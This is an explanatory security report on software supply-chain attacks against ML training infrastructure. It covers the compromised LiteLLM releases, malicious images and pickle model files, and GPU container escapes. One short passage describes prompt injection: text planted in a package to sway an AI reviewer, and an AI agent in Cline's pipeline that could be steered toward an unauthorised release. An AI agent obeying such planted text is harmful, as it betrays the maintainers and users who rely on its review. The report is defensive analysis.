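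A simpler clue is a package version with no matching GitHub release, as in March. Willison (2026) saw the same pattern a week later in an attack on axios, a popular JavaScript library. Checking for a release works when an attacker uploads directly to the registry with a stolen token. It would have found nothing wrong in October, because the public repository had a label for version 1.107.0.

Attackers also adapt to scanners. *The Package Was Not Hiding Malware. It Was Training the Reviewer* (Wes, 2026) describes Amazon's findings that operators linked to North Korea split malicious behaviour across several packages. One package holds encrypted content and another holds the code to decrypt it, so a scanner that examines them one at a time detects little wrong with either. Other packages fetch their instructions from a web address whose content changes after the scan.

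AI reviewers add a further risk, since an attacker could put text in a package to persuade the reviewer to approve it. We found no public proof that this has worked on a package reviewer, but a closely related attack has worked on the coding tool Cline. An AI agent in Cline's build pipeline read text written by an outsider and had permission to run commands, which opened a path to an unauthorised release.

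Scanners are useful mainly because they get compromised packages reported sooner. They should run without access to passwords, because a compromised scanner can expose them, as happened with Trivy.

### Publishing without stored passwords

Trusted publishing removes the need for a permanent upload token, which an attacker could steal. A maintainer tells PyPI which repository and workflow (a scripted job in the build pipeline) may publish the package. When that workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed statement of its identity. PyPI checks the statement and returns a short-lived upload token.

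This would have made the March attack much harder if the maintainers had also deleted their old tokens and kept the scanner out of the publishing job, where it could have requested a new token.

Trusted publishing stops attacks that use stolen upload tokens, but the claim in Mozilla.ai's post that it "eliminates the attack vector entirely" is too strong for malicious releases in general. LiteLLM had adopted trusted publishing by October, and the attacker used the trusted workflow to publish the malicious release.

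The identity check can also be wrong. In October 2026 Bloom Security disclosed a flaw in trusted publishing on npm, the main registry for JavaScript. Adebayo explains that npm identified trusted repositories by name and ignored their permanent ID numbers. If a project renamed or closed its GitHub account, a stranger could take the old name, set up a matching repository, and might be able to publish as the project without stealing anything.

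Bloom found more than 1,500 vulnerable packages, with over 10 million combined downloads. LiteLLM alone gets that many in about four days, so most of these packages must be little used, although other software can still depend on them indirectly. GitHub fixed the flaw on October 2, almost four months after Bloom reported it. Bloom also blocked a customer's AI agent from installing one of the vulnerable packages, though that package was not necessarily malicious.

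### What a signature would have shown in October

A signature lets a user check who released a file and whether anyone has changed it since. LiteLLM signs its container images with Cosign, a tool from the open-source project Sigstore. Until November it used a stored key, and according to the release notes for *pypi litellm 1.86.1*, the same key signed every release.

A user who checked the signature on the malicious October image would have found it valid. The signature would have correctly shown that the image came from LiteLLM's own pipeline and that nobody had altered it afterwards. But checking it couldn't have revealed that the pipeline had fetched its code from a look-alike repository, or that the two engineers' approvals came from a thief.

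On November 15 LiteLLM switched to keyless signing, in which the workflow proves its identity each time and gets a certificate that lasts only minutes, so there is no permanent key to steal. The check printed in Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) accepts a signature only from the release workflow on the main branch of LiteLLM's release repository. But the October attacker changed that repository before running the release, so the malicious image would most likely have passed this check as well.

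SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a set of standards for provenance, a record of how a file was built. The build system signs this record, which states which workflow made the file, from which commit and on what kind of machine. LiteLLM listed SLSA provenance among the additions to its pipeline after March.

Provenance could have exposed the October release only if it recorded where the code came from. GitHub's standard tool records the repository that contains the workflow, which here was LiteLLM's genuine release repository, but it doesn't automatically record code that the workflow fetches from elsewhere. Because LiteLLM had moved its releases into a separate repository for safety, the basic provenance statement gives users less information about the code's source. A fuller statement would have included the source address "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of the real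 "BerriAI/litellm". A person might well have missed the extra hyphen, but a program comparing the two addresses would have rejected the release.

Signatures and build statements would have been more useful in March, because the attacker bypassed the pipeline and couldn't have produced a valid build statement from it. They would still have protected only users whose tools reject packages without a valid statement.

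### Limiting what malicious code can reach

If a bad package gets through, the damage it can do depends on what data it can read and where it can send that data. In an isolated build, a team installs and compiles its packages on a temporary machine with no valuable credentials, then copies the finished environment to the cluster. This protects against malicious build scripts but not against a malicious .pth file, which is copied with the environment and runs again on the training machine. The training job therefore also needs narrow permissions.

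Limits on outgoing traffic can stop the theft even while the malware runs. The October stealer encrypted everything it collected before sending it, and Park (2026), in the Korean-language *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, points out that captured network traffic therefore can't reveal what it took. Firewalls have to filter such traffic by destination, since they can't read its contents. The stealer used litellm.dev, a domain registered only eight days before the release. A blocklist of known bad addresses would probably have missed it, but an allowlist of the few addresses a training job needs would have blocked it.

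Such a list has gaps. It won't stop malware from hiding stolen data in DNS lookups, as the torchtriton attack did, unless the firewall restricts those too. The October backdoor read the address of its control server from a file on GitHub, a site that many teams have to permit. An attacker could also upload stolen data to an account at an approved cloud service. And the rules have to cover the internal metadata server, which malware can reach without using the internet.

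The table compares all eight defences against four ways of getting a malicious package installed. "Blocks" means that the malicious code never runs.

| Defence | Confusion between registries | Look-alike or invented name | Stolen publishing credentials | Captured build pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockfile with hashes | Blocks, if written before the attack | Fails, and locks in the wrong package | Blocks until the next update | Blocks until the next update |
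| Waiting period | Blocks, if somebody finds the malware in time | Weak, as names can go unnoticed for months | Blocks, if somebody finds the malware in time | Blocks, if somebody finds the malware in time |
| Package proxy | Blocks, if it reserves internal names | Blocks, if new packages need approval | Fails without a delay | Fails without a delay |
| Scanning | Catches some | Catches some | Catches some | Catches some |
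| Trusted publishing | Fails | Fails | Blocks stolen upload tokens | Fails |
| Signed build statement | Blocks, if the installer expects a particular publisher | Fails, as attackers can sign their own packages | Blocks, if the installer rejects unsigned releases | Usually fails, but leaves evidence |
| Isolated builds | Limit theft during installation | Limit theft during installation | Make the credentials harder to steal | Keep outsiders' code away from the release, but not an owner's commands |
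| Limits on outgoing traffic | Limit theft | Limit theft | Limit theft | Limit theft |

Lockfiles and waiting periods before installing new releases are the defences that reliably keep malicious code from running when an attacker controls a package's release pipeline, and users have to set up both themselves. Maintainers' measures mostly prove that a release came through the proper process, which doesn't help when the attacker controls that process.

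### What LiteLLM changed after each attack

After March, LiteLLM worked on the weaknesses that TeamPCP had used. Dholakia and Jaff replaced the exposed credentials, pinned their GitHub build tools to specific versions and planned a waiting period for new versions. They also deleted roughly 6,000 old branches. Dholakia writes in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* that the company also moved publishing to its own repository and stopped anyone from changing a release label on Docker Hub after publication.

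Some of these defences worked in October, when the release repository's approval rules forced the attacker to switch them off, a far more visible step. The Hacker News reports that this happened between 10:08 and 11:08 UTC, at least half an hour before the malicious upload. It was between three and four in the morning in California, but an alarm that woke somebody when the rules changed might have stopped the release.

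Other changes didn't block the route the attacker took. Deleting old branches didn't stop the attacker from creating new ones. In May, LiteLLM still planned to extend its automatic workflow checks to the release repository, but those checks look for mistakes in the workflow files and wouldn't have stopped someone with an owner's token.

Jensen and Wang report that after the October attack, LiteLLM removed all but one member from its GitHub organisation and began revoking every token for its internal systems and outside services. It replaced the image-signing key on October 23, three weeks before it moved to keyless signing. LiteLLM also had the security firm Trail of Bits review its code, and it opened a private registry that gives organisations the most serious fixes before the public gets them, but also gives them one more publishing system to trust. Customers of its existing enterprise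 registry had escaped the October attack.

Revoking the tokens dealt with the actual cause. Keyless signing is an improvement, but it wouldn't have stopped the October release, and neither would any approval rule that a GitHub owner can switch off. Requiring a second approval outside GitHub, for instance at the registry with a physical key, would be a stronger safeguard, because one stolen token could no longer both change the rules and publish a release.

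## What can be wrong with a ready-made machine image, container or model file?

A lockfile covers only the packages a team installs itself. Much of the software on a training machine comes preinstalled in an image that somebody else built.

Teams use ready-made images because the software on a GPU system has to be compatible. Each build of PyTorch works with a particular version of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs, and each version of CUDA needs a recent enough driver. Other libraries with their own GPU code have to match both PyTorch and CUDA, and compiling them can take hours. A machine image supplies an operating system and driver that work together. A container image, the stored file from which a container starts, supplies compatible versions of CUDA and the training libraries.

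A bad machine image does more damage than a bad container image. A machine image includes the kernel, so malicious code in it controls the server before the training job begins. Malicious code in a container image starts with only the container's permissions, although these usually include access to the job's data and credentials.

### How a team selects an image

Amazon gives every machine image an ID, which always refers to the same image. But each new version has a new ID, and so does each copy in another Amazon region, so scripts that need the newest version of Ubuntu often search for it by name.

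Container images come from registries such as Docker Hub, where most people select an image by its tag, a label such as "latest" or "3.12". The publisher can usually move a tag to a different image. Each image also has a digest, a hash of its contents, so requesting an image by its digest either returns that exact image or fails.

### Searches that return a stranger's image

Anyone can publish a machine image in Amazon's public catalogue under a name that resembles an official one. A search by name is therefore safe only with an owner filter, which limits the results to publishers the team trusts. *whoAMI* (Datadog Security Labs, 2025) showed what can happen when a script omits the filter.

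Such a script searches for every image whose name fits a pattern, sorts the results by date and starts a server from the newest. An attacker only has to publish a newer image with a name that fits. Amazon also lets users share an image privately with another account, so an attacker could target one company without anyone else seeing the image. As with torchtriton, the weakness is relying on a name to establish who published something.

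Datadog found the mistake at about 1% of the organisations it monitors and estimated that it affects thousands of Amazon accounts. Amazon's internal systems had the same problem. In coordination with Amazon's security team, Datadog's researchers published exact copies of two official images under matching names, then recorded tens of thousands of events showing that those systems were using the copies. Amazon fixed this within three days of the report and said the systems were not in production and had no access to customer data. A tool Amazon had published to help customers start servers had the same flaw.

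Amazon checked its logs and found no sign that anyone except the researchers had used the technique. However, public images with malicious contents exist, and Datadog Security Labs points to cases from 2018 and 2020.

In December 2024 Amazon introduced Allowed AMIs, a setting that restricts an account to images from approved publishers. This is safer than correcting scripts one at a time because it also covers future scripts, but customers have to turn it on. A few days earlier, Terraform, a popular tool for setting up cloud servers, had started warning users about the missing filter.

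### Secrets and backdoors inside the image

An image from the right publisher can still be unsafe. In 2012, Marco Balduzzi and colleagues published a study of more than 5,000 public Amazon images. About a fifth contained leftover credentials that could let an outsider log in. The researchers also recovered deleted files from nearly all the images they tested for this.

Credentials left in an image can harm its users or its publisher. If a publisher forgets to remove their own SSH key from the list of authorized keys, they can log in to servers that other people start from the image. If they leave a password or private key in the image, everyone who downloads it gets a copy.

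Deleting a secret from a container image often doesn't remove it. The image is a stack of layers, and each layer stores only the changes to those below it. A build step that deletes a password file hides the file from the running container, but the earlier layer still holds it, and anyone with the image can extract it.

*Secrets Revealed in Container Images* (Dahlmanns and Decker, 2023) examined 337,171 images from Docker Hub and 8,076 private registries and found secrets in 8.5% of them, including 52,107 private keys and 3,158 keys for online services. Many of the private keys were in use, and an internet scan found 275,269 hosts that identified themselves with one. Anyone who extracts such a key from an image can impersonate the hosts that use it.

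Secrets in images are hard to count reliably. Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz (2026), in *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images*, scanned 52,895 images that account for 84.7% of all downloads from Docker Hub. A secret scanner raised alarms for 76.9% of them. They checked 1,100 of the alarms by hand and judged only three to be plausible working credentials. Most of the others were checksums, test keys and examples from documentation.

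At a rate of three in 1,100, about 13,000 of the scanner's 4.9 million alarms would be plausible credentials, though the number could be anywhere from roughly 5,000 to 39,000 given the study's margin of error. An attacker can sort through the false alarms automatically by trying each credential. A team that blocks every image with an alarm would have to reject three-quarters of the most important images on Docker Hub.

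Deliberately malicious images seem to be much rarer. An earlier study that Kapelinski and colleagues cite found 42 among 2.2 million Docker Hub images, or about one in 53,000. The study used only one detection tool, so the true number is probably higher.

### Images that nobody has updated

An image doesn't change after its publisher builds it, so it keeps every security flaw that people later discover in its software. Of the images that Kapelinski and colleagues scanned, 96.3% had at least one known flaw and 93.4% had at least one rated critical. The median was 414 flaws for images updated within a year and 1,085 for older ones. These counts are too high because the researchers added the results of three scanners without removing duplicates, but the difference between newer and older images is still large.

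Many of these flaws come from the base image. Most publishers start from someone else's base, such as the small Linux system Alpine, and add their own layers. When the maintainers of the base fix a flaw, images built on the old version stay vulnerable until their publishers rebuild them. The researchers found that 1.13 million images had inherited one flaw in zlib, a compression library. *Docker under Siege*, a 2025 review, cites research in which about 70% of derived images used an outdated base, with a median delay of more than five months.

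Choosing a popular image doesn't help, since the scan found practically no correlation between an image's downloads and its number of flaws. An image with a clean scan can still have flaws. Only 2.7% of the distinct flaws were found by all three scanners, and the best scanner found about two-thirds of the total.

These figures describe Docker Hub's most widely used images, not deep-learning images in particular. Deep-learning images may well do worse, because they contain a lot of software and teams are reluctant to change a combination of driver and libraries that works.

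A long list of flaws doesn't mean an attacker can use them. Many are in programs that a training job never runs, or require a network connection that the job doesn't accept. A flaw in an image-decoding library is more serious if the training data comes from strangers. Outdated kernels and GPU drivers deserve the most attention on a shared host, because they are part of the barrier between tenants.

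### Tags that move to a malicious image

Teams that want to avoid outdated images often use a tag like "latest", which moves to each new release. Such a tag can also lead to a malicious image, as it did in the October attack on LiteLLM. According to The Hacker News, the malicious container images appeared at 11:46 UTC, a few minutes after the malicious package on PyPI. Four Docker Hub tags led to them: "v1.107.0", "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable". LiteLLM removed the tags or moved them back to clean images at 14:20, so the tags led to malicious images for 2 hours 34 minutes, 51 minutes longer than the package was available on PyPI.

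The attacker probably didn't need to move the "latest" tag separately, because LiteLLM had set it to advance automatically whenever a new stable version came out. Users could also get version 1.107.0 without choosing it. By default, Kubernetes checks the registry each time it starts a container with the tag "latest", so a crash and restart during those hours could have replaced a clean copy with the malicious one. Moving the tag back afterwards didn't remove the malicious image from machines that had already downloaded it.

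The permanent version tags that LiteLLM introduced after March didn't help, because the attacker published a new version instead of replacing an old one, and a tag like "latest" has to move to each new version. LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* now advises against using "latest" in production and recommends selecting images by digest.

### What the safeguards prevent

The table compares four safeguards. "Fixed ID or digest" means an ID for an Amazon machine image and a digest for a container.

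| Safeguard | Stranger's image | Secrets or backdoors from the publisher | Outdated software | Tag moved to a malicious image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ID or digest | Prevents a later switch, but not a wrong first choice | No protection | Makes it worse unless somebody updates the ID or digest | Prevents |
| Owner filter | Prevents | No protection | Helps if the search picks the newest image | No protection, as the image comes from the right account |
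| Rebuilding from source | Prevents, if the base image is genuine | Avoids those in the finished image, but not those in its base | Prevents, if repeated regularly with current packages | Prevents, unless the source or base is also malicious |
| Signature check | Prevents, if it requires a particular signer | No protection | No protection, as old signatures stay valid | Prevents, unless the attacker controls the signing process |

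A digest guarantees that the image is the one the team tested. A team that selected its image by digest before the attack would have been safe without checking any signature. A signature helps when the team chooses its next image, but the malicious October image had a valid one, so LiteLLM now tells users to trust the old signing key only for images from before that release.

Rebuilding from source gives a team the most control, but the result can still depend on other people's servers. The images for one LiteLLM release line stopped building after the contents of a live package repository changed. The project had fixed the base image by digest, but the build also installed Python from that repository. A malicious change there could have ended up in the finished image, so the packages fetched during a build need fixed versions and hashes too.

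For most training teams, the practical arrangement is to build an image on a schedule from a fixed base, test it, and refer to it by its digest everywhere until the next build. Urgent kernel or driver fixes can't wait for the schedule.

### Model files that run code

Teams also download models that other people have trained, and some model files are programs. Pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects, stores a list of instructions for rebuilding the object. Most instructions create something harmless, such as a number or a list, but some import a Python function and call it with values from the file. Pickle needs these calls to restore complicated objects. The file's author chooses the function and can pick one that runs commands on the computer. Loading the model then runs the author's code with the training job's permissions.

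Safetensors was designed to avoid this. A safetensors file has a header that gives the name, type, shape and position of each array of numbers, followed by the numbers. It has no instruction for calling a function, so the loader has nothing to run. The numbers can still encode a hidden behaviour in the model. A model's download page may also offer separate Python files, which some libraries will run if the user allows it.

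Pickle files are still common enough to be a concern. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular file had 7.2 million downloads a month.

Pickle can also affect teams that never download a stranger's model. PyTorch's ordinary save function uses it, so checkpoints are often pickle files. Someone who can write to the platform's storage may be able to replace a checkpoint and run code on the GPU machines at the next restart.

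One defence is a restricted loader, which permits only functions on an approved list. PyTorch uses one by default. Restricted loaders sometimes reject good models, because a legitimate file may need a function that isn't on the list. Qin and colleagues report that the loader presented in *PickleBall* (2025) refused 51 of 252 harmless models. Such refusals tempt users to turn the protection off. Restricted loaders also don't stop every attack. In *ShadowPickle* (2026), Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun got malicious files past PyTorch's default loader.

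Hugging Face and other sites rely on scanners, which inspect a file without loading it. Most compare the functions a file uses with lists of safe or dangerous ones, but Python and its libraries offer so many ways to run a command that nobody can list them all. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) found 133 functions an attacker could use, and 89% of them got past even the best scanner tested. They also found 22 ways that common AI libraries load pickle data, 19 of which every scanner missed. A year later, the most successful attack by Pradhan and colleagues still evaded scanners 63% of the time.

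Scanners also raise many false alarms. In tests by Qin and colleagues, PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, flagged about a quarter of harmless models, and Fickling, a stricter scanner, flagged nearly all of them. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of the popular files "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 by hand and found nothing malicious.

Their own scanner, DITTO, works out what a file's instructions would do without running them, then gives the suspicious steps to a language model to judge. It caught all 92 malicious files in their test and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. This is a big improvement, but most of the malicious files used known attacks. DITTO also uses PyTorch's list of approved functions to decide which steps need a closer look, and Pradhan and colleagues had already defeated the loader that enforces that list.

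The safest rule is to accept only safetensors files from outside. If a model exists only as a pickle file, the team can load it once on a temporary machine with no credentials or network connection, and save the numbers as safetensors. Any malicious code would run on that machine, where it would find no credentials to steal and could not send data out. It could still tamper with the converted file, but the training machine would read only numbers from that file.

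## Why can a container on a shared GPU server take over the whole machine?

Malicious code from a package, image or model file usually starts inside a container, which is supposed to confine it. On a shared GPU server, customers upload their own images, so an attacker can run such code without tricking anyone. Since 2024, researchers have repeatedly found ways for an image to take over the host through the software that gives containers access to GPUs.

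### How a container gets a GPU

To use a GPU, a container needs access to the GPU driver in the host's kernel and NVIDIA libraries that match the driver's version. Customers can't put the right libraries in an image because different hosts run different driver versions. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit therefore adds the host's libraries to a container each time it starts.

Wiz traced the steps for Docker, the best-known program for running containers. Docker creates a description of the container, and the toolkit adds a startup step, called a hook, to that description. A program called runc starts building the container, then pauses and runs the hook, which adds the GPU devices and libraries. Then runc applies the remaining security restrictions and starts the customer's program.

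The hook runs on the host with administrator rights, which it needs to attach host files to a container. But it processes files that the customer supplied, and does so before the container's restrictions are all in force. If those files can make the hook do something unintended, it does so on the host, outside the container. NVIDIA wrote the toolkit to make GPUs work in containers, but this makes it part of the barrier between customers too. Many Kubernetes clusters install it through NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which deploys it to GPU machines automatically, so one flaw can affect every GPU machine in the cluster.

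Wiz's researchers originally wanted to know whether customers sharing a GPU could access each other's models and data through the GPU itself. They put that question aside after seeing how much of the toolkit an attacker could reach.

### Files that changed after the toolkit checked them

The first flaw they found, CVE-2024-0132, scored 9.0 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. It was in a compatibility feature that looked for certain NVIDIA libraries inside the customer's image and attached them at a second location in the same container. The toolkit first checked that every path stayed inside the container, then attached the files one at a time.

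Attaching one item could change where the next path led, so a path that had passed the check could point to the host's own disk by the time the toolkit used it. The check was reliable only if the files stayed the same until then, but the customer controlled those files.

The attacker's container could then read the host's entire disk, including other customers' files and the host's credentials. It couldn't write to the disk, but it could send requests to Docker through a communication channel that appears as a file. Docker accepts requests from anyone who can use that channel, so the attacker could use it to start a new container with full rights over the host.

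NVIDIA released a fix on September 26, 2024, which was 25 days after Wiz reported the flaw. NVIDIA's security team later found that the fix was incomplete. Platforms that had installed it were still vulnerable to the remaining flaw, CVE-2025-23359, and needed a second toolkit update.

### Settings that came with the customer's image

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes the next flaw, which was simpler. Images can include environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start, and one of the toolkit's hooks inherited these settings from the customer's image. Some environment variables make a program load extra code, so a customer could make the hook load code from the image and run it as administrator on the host.

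The malicious image took three lines to define. Wiz demonstrated the attack at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin in May 2025 and earned $30,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking*. NVIDIA's fix stops the image's settings from reaching the hook.

NVIDIAScape and the 2024 flaw both involved the feature that lets an image bring its own CUDA compatibility libraries. Platforms that couldn't update in July 2025 could switch off the affected hook instead. A platform that had already disabled the feature because its customers didn't need it would have avoided NVIDIAScape without knowing about it.

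The toolkit has had at least five serious flaws in two years.

| Flaw | Made public | Severity | What went wrong | Fixed in toolkit version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | September 2024 | 9.0 | Files changed between check and use | 1.16.2 |
| CVE-2025-23359 | 2025 | 8.3 | The first fix was incomplete | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 (NVIDIAScape) | July 2025 | 9.0 | A hook accepted settings from the image | 1.17.8 |
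| CVE-2025-23267 | July 2025 | 8.5 | A hook followed a misleading link in the image | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | July 2026 | 8.5 | Something changed between check and use | 1.19.1 |

CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN454* (2025) reproduces the NVIDIA bulletin that describes the two flaws from July 2025. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* describes the newest flaw as a race between check and use, the same kind of mistake as in 2024. Fixes also take time to reach customers. AWS's *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2026-297* (2026) dates the update for the 2026 flaw in Amazon's version of Linux to July 20, which was 19 days after the flaw became public.

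### How far an escape can reach

Wiz estimated that the 2024 flaw affected more than 35% of cloud environments. SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Security Flaw Exposes Cloud AI Systems to Host Takeover* gives this as 35% of environments that use NVIDIA GPUs, a smaller group. Wiz put the figure for NVIDIAScape at 37%, according to The Hacker News (2025). These percentages are a poor measure of the danger to other customers on the same machine, because a company that runs only its own containers counts the same as a platform that runs different customers' containers together.

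Wiz's tests on two real AI services are better evidence of that danger. Ben-Sasson and Riancho uploaded a malicious model to Replicate, a service that runs AI models for its customers, and escaped from its container. On the host they found the password to a central database that queued jobs for the whole service. The password gave access to customers' prompts and the models' answers, for both private and public models, and would have let an attacker interfere with them.

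At DigitalOcean's Paperspace, a GPU cloud, the host held powerful credentials for the Kubernetes cluster. The researchers could use these to list more than 700 machines and reach customers' passwords, source code and models. In each case, the container flaw gave them access to only one host. They reached everything else through far-reaching credentials that the platform had left on that host.

### NVIDIAScape a year later

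The 2026 neocloud audit tested 25 GPU cloud providers between April and July and found NVIDIAScape still present at several of them, nine months to a year after NVIDIA had fixed it. Nanos and colleagues tested for it with a harmless version of the attack, an image that left a marker if the toolkit ran its code with administrator rights.

At these providers, the test gave the researchers control of the virtual machine running the container. They didn't try to break out of the virtual machine in this test, though their overall list of results includes such breakouts. If the container had been running directly on the physical server, the same outdated software would have given them control of the server and exposed every customer on it.

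The virtual machine was useful here because a flaw in the toolkit doesn't also break the hypervisor. An attacker needs a second, unrelated flaw, and the provider gets more time to install updates. This only works if each customer has a separate virtual machine. If a platform put several customers' containers into one large virtual machine, an escape would still reach all of them.

The flaw lasted long after a fix was available because providers were slow to update. Only a handful of them automatically monitored security bulletins, and most of the rest updated monthly or less often. One low-rated provider was running Docker 29.1.3, which has a flaw that Docker fixed in 29.5.1. Larger companies missed updates too. Microsoft's Azure passed the checks on the toolkit and runc, but its NVIDIA driver was out of date.

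### Other ways out in 2026

The Docker flaw closely resembles NVIDIAScape. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-41567* explains that when a user uploaded a compressed archive to a container, Docker unpacked it using a program from the container's own files, and ran that program with administrator rights on the host. A malicious image could include a fake version of that program. Imperva's *CopyEscape* describes how a malicious container could also overwrite files on a user's machine when the user copied something out of it.

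The kernel is a bigger problem because every ordinary container on a host uses it directly. Copy Fail, a flaw researchers disclosed in spring 2026, had been in Linux since 2017. Linux keeps recently read files in memory, and containers built on the same base image share one copy of that image's files. Copy Fail let an ordinary program alter the shared copy, four bytes at a time.

*Copy Fail* (Im, 2026) showed how one container could change a Python file in memory and make a neighbouring container run the altered version. The file on disk stayed the same, so disk scanners would have found nothing. GPU customers are probably more exposed to this attack than most, because so many of them start from the same few PyTorch and CUDA images. Im also used the flaw to get a command line on the host at Amazon's managed Kubernetes service.

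More kernel escapes followed. *Chyba GhostLock umožňuje uniknout z kontejneru a získat roota* (Krčmář) describes GhostLock, which became public in July. *18 лет в ядре Linux* (Antipov, 2026) reports that SCTPhantom, which followed in August, had been in the kernel for 18 years.

In September the security company DepthFirst published a working attack on Ubuntu Linux. Linux kernel developers had fixed the flaw almost seven weeks earlier, but Ubuntu hadn't yet released the fix to its users. According to The Hacker News' *Exploit Released for Unpatched Ubuntu Linux Flaw Enabling Host-Root Container Escape* (2026), DepthFirst found the flaw with an AI model trained to look for vulnerabilities, and a researcher at OpenAI reported it independently. If several groups can find a flaw at about the same time, an attacker may well find it too before everyone has the fix.

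A GPU host also has NVIDIA's driver in its kernel, and containers send requests to it directly. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reports 98 driver flaws in NVIDIA's September 30 bulletin, 63 of them rated high. Not all of them would allow a container escape, and some affect only Windows.

On December 6, NHN Cloud, a large South Korean provider, announced that intruders had exploited NVIDIA driver flaws to breach containers in its Gwangju region. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026) reports that the company also found a compromised hypervisor and signs that some customers' machines on it had communicated with the outside. NHN Cloud hasn't named the flaws or confirmed any theft of personal data, and it is unclear how the intruders got from the containers to the hypervisor.

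### Stronger barriers and what they cost

Sandboxed containers start from ordinary container images but add a barrier between the customer's program and the host's kernel.

gVisor, which Google developed, is a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program on the host. It handles most of the container's requests itself, so the container can't reach most of the host kernel's code. This stops Copy Fail, according to Im. It didn't stop CVE-2024-0132, because the toolkit was working on the host, outside gVisor. Wiz confirmed that host files could appear inside a gVisor container, although taking over the host from there needed extra work on some systems. GPU requests are another weak point, since gVisor passes many of them on to the host's driver.

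Kata Containers starts a small virtual machine for each container or group of closely related containers. The host can assign a GPU to that virtual machine, which then uses its own copy of the driver. An attacker who exploits a flaw in that driver or in the virtual machine's kernel gains control of the virtual machine but not the host. A normal virtual machine with an assigned GPU provides the same separation, and customers are usually given administrator rights inside it.

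| Arrangement | What an attacker must break | Effect on speed | How many customers fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The toolkit, GPU driver, container software or host kernel | Almost none | Many per GPU |
| gVisor | gVisor and the limits around it, or the toolkit or GPU driver on the host | Slower file and network access, little effect on GPU calculations | Nearly as many |
| Kata Containers | The small virtual machine's kernel, then the hypervisor or host code that serves it | Slower start, some extra memory | Usually one per GPU |
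| Virtual machine with an assigned GPU | The hypervisor or host code that serves it | Slower start, little effect on GPU calculations | Usually one per GPU |

How much time gVisor or a virtual machine adds depends on the job. A training run that reads millions of small image files will slow down more under gVisor than one that spends nearly all its time on GPU calculations. An extra minute to start a virtual machine hardly matters for a run that lasts days, but it's a nuisance for a test that takes 30 seconds.

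The main objection to virtual machines is that fewer people can share a server. A server with eight GPUs can assign whole GPUs to at most eight virtual machines. If a GPU costs $5 an hour, five people sharing it through containers pay $1 each, while one person with a whole GPU pays $5 even when it sits idle. NVIDIA's vGPU software partly solves this by letting several virtual machines share one GPU. But it also adds more shared software to the host, and the September bulletin listed a critical flaw in it.

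Virtual machines can also fail to isolate guests from the host. In October 2026 a researcher published PwnEscape, a flaw in the Linux networking code that hosts use to handle their guests' traffic. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports a severity of 9.3. On Vercel's live cloud service, which runs each customer's code in a small virtual machine, every network packet could leak about 32 bytes of the host's memory. An attacker who happened to hit the right part of memory could read a credential of a few hundred bytes with about ten packets. The researcher also crashed and took over hosts, but only in a laboratory copy of Vercel's setup, and Vercel said nobody had read customers' data.

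Virtual machines are much harder to escape than containers, though PwnEscape and the NHN Cloud breach are good reasons not to call them safe. Kernel flaws repeatedly gave attackers ways to escape containers in 2026, while flaws that let an attacker cross from a guest virtual machine to its host are rarer.

### Sharing within one organisation

Ordinary containers are a poor barrier between strangers. A malicious customer can choose the container image, try to break out as often as the platform allows, and wait for the next publicly disclosed flaw. Wiz recommends at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualization, in any service with several tenants.

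Containers make more sense inside one company or university, where the people sharing the cluster have contracts and named accounts and gain little by attacking a colleague. Administrators can restrict which images people run, which removes the easiest way to exploit flaws like NVIDIAScape, and they can update all the hosts without negotiating with customers. Containers also start quickly and let several people use one GPU for notebooks and small tests.

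Careful configuration also stops some kernel attacks. Red Hat tested Fragnesia, one of four related kernel flaws that appeared within about two weeks in spring 2026, on its container platform OpenShift. The attack failed against the default settings. It failed again after the tester gave the container administrator rights and removed several protections, because SELinux, a set of access rules the kernel enforces, blocked a step the attack needed.

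The vendor tested its own product against one attack, and the result doesn't apply to every flaw. The September attack on Ubuntu used a communication feature that Docker and Kubernetes allow by default because ordinary programs rely on it. Blocking that feature would also break a lot of legitimate software.

Trust between colleagues also doesn't protect against outsiders' code. An attacker who compromises a package used in one researcher's notebook can try the same container escapes as a malicious customer. An organisation can keep most of the savings from sharing by running low-value work in containers on shared hosts and putting jobs that hold valuable weights or patient records on separate hosts with different credentials.

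## Can one customer spy on or damage another's work on the same GPU without breaking out?

An attacker who escapes from a container gains control of the whole host. Programs that stay inside their containers still share a GPU with other customers' programs, and how much one customer can spy on or damage another's work depends mostly on how the platform divides the GPU.

### Three ways to share a GPU

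The simplest way to share a GPU is time-slicing, in which customers take turns. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) gives the default length of a turn as 250 milliseconds. When a turn ends, the next customer's program gets the processor cores, but the first customer's data usually stays in GPU memory because moving tens of gigabytes out and back would take longer than the turn.

NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) runs several programs at once on different cores of the same GPU. Each program has its own memory addresses, but a fatal error in one can stop the others. NVIDIA designed MPS mainly for programs that work together, so it is a poor choice for unrelated customers.

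Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides some NVIDIA data-centre GPUs into up to seven hardware partitions, each with its own cores and its own share of the memory and cache.

The table compares what customers share when each runs in a container. The address-translation cache stores recent translations of a program's memory addresses into physical locations.

| Part | Time-slicing | MPS | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|
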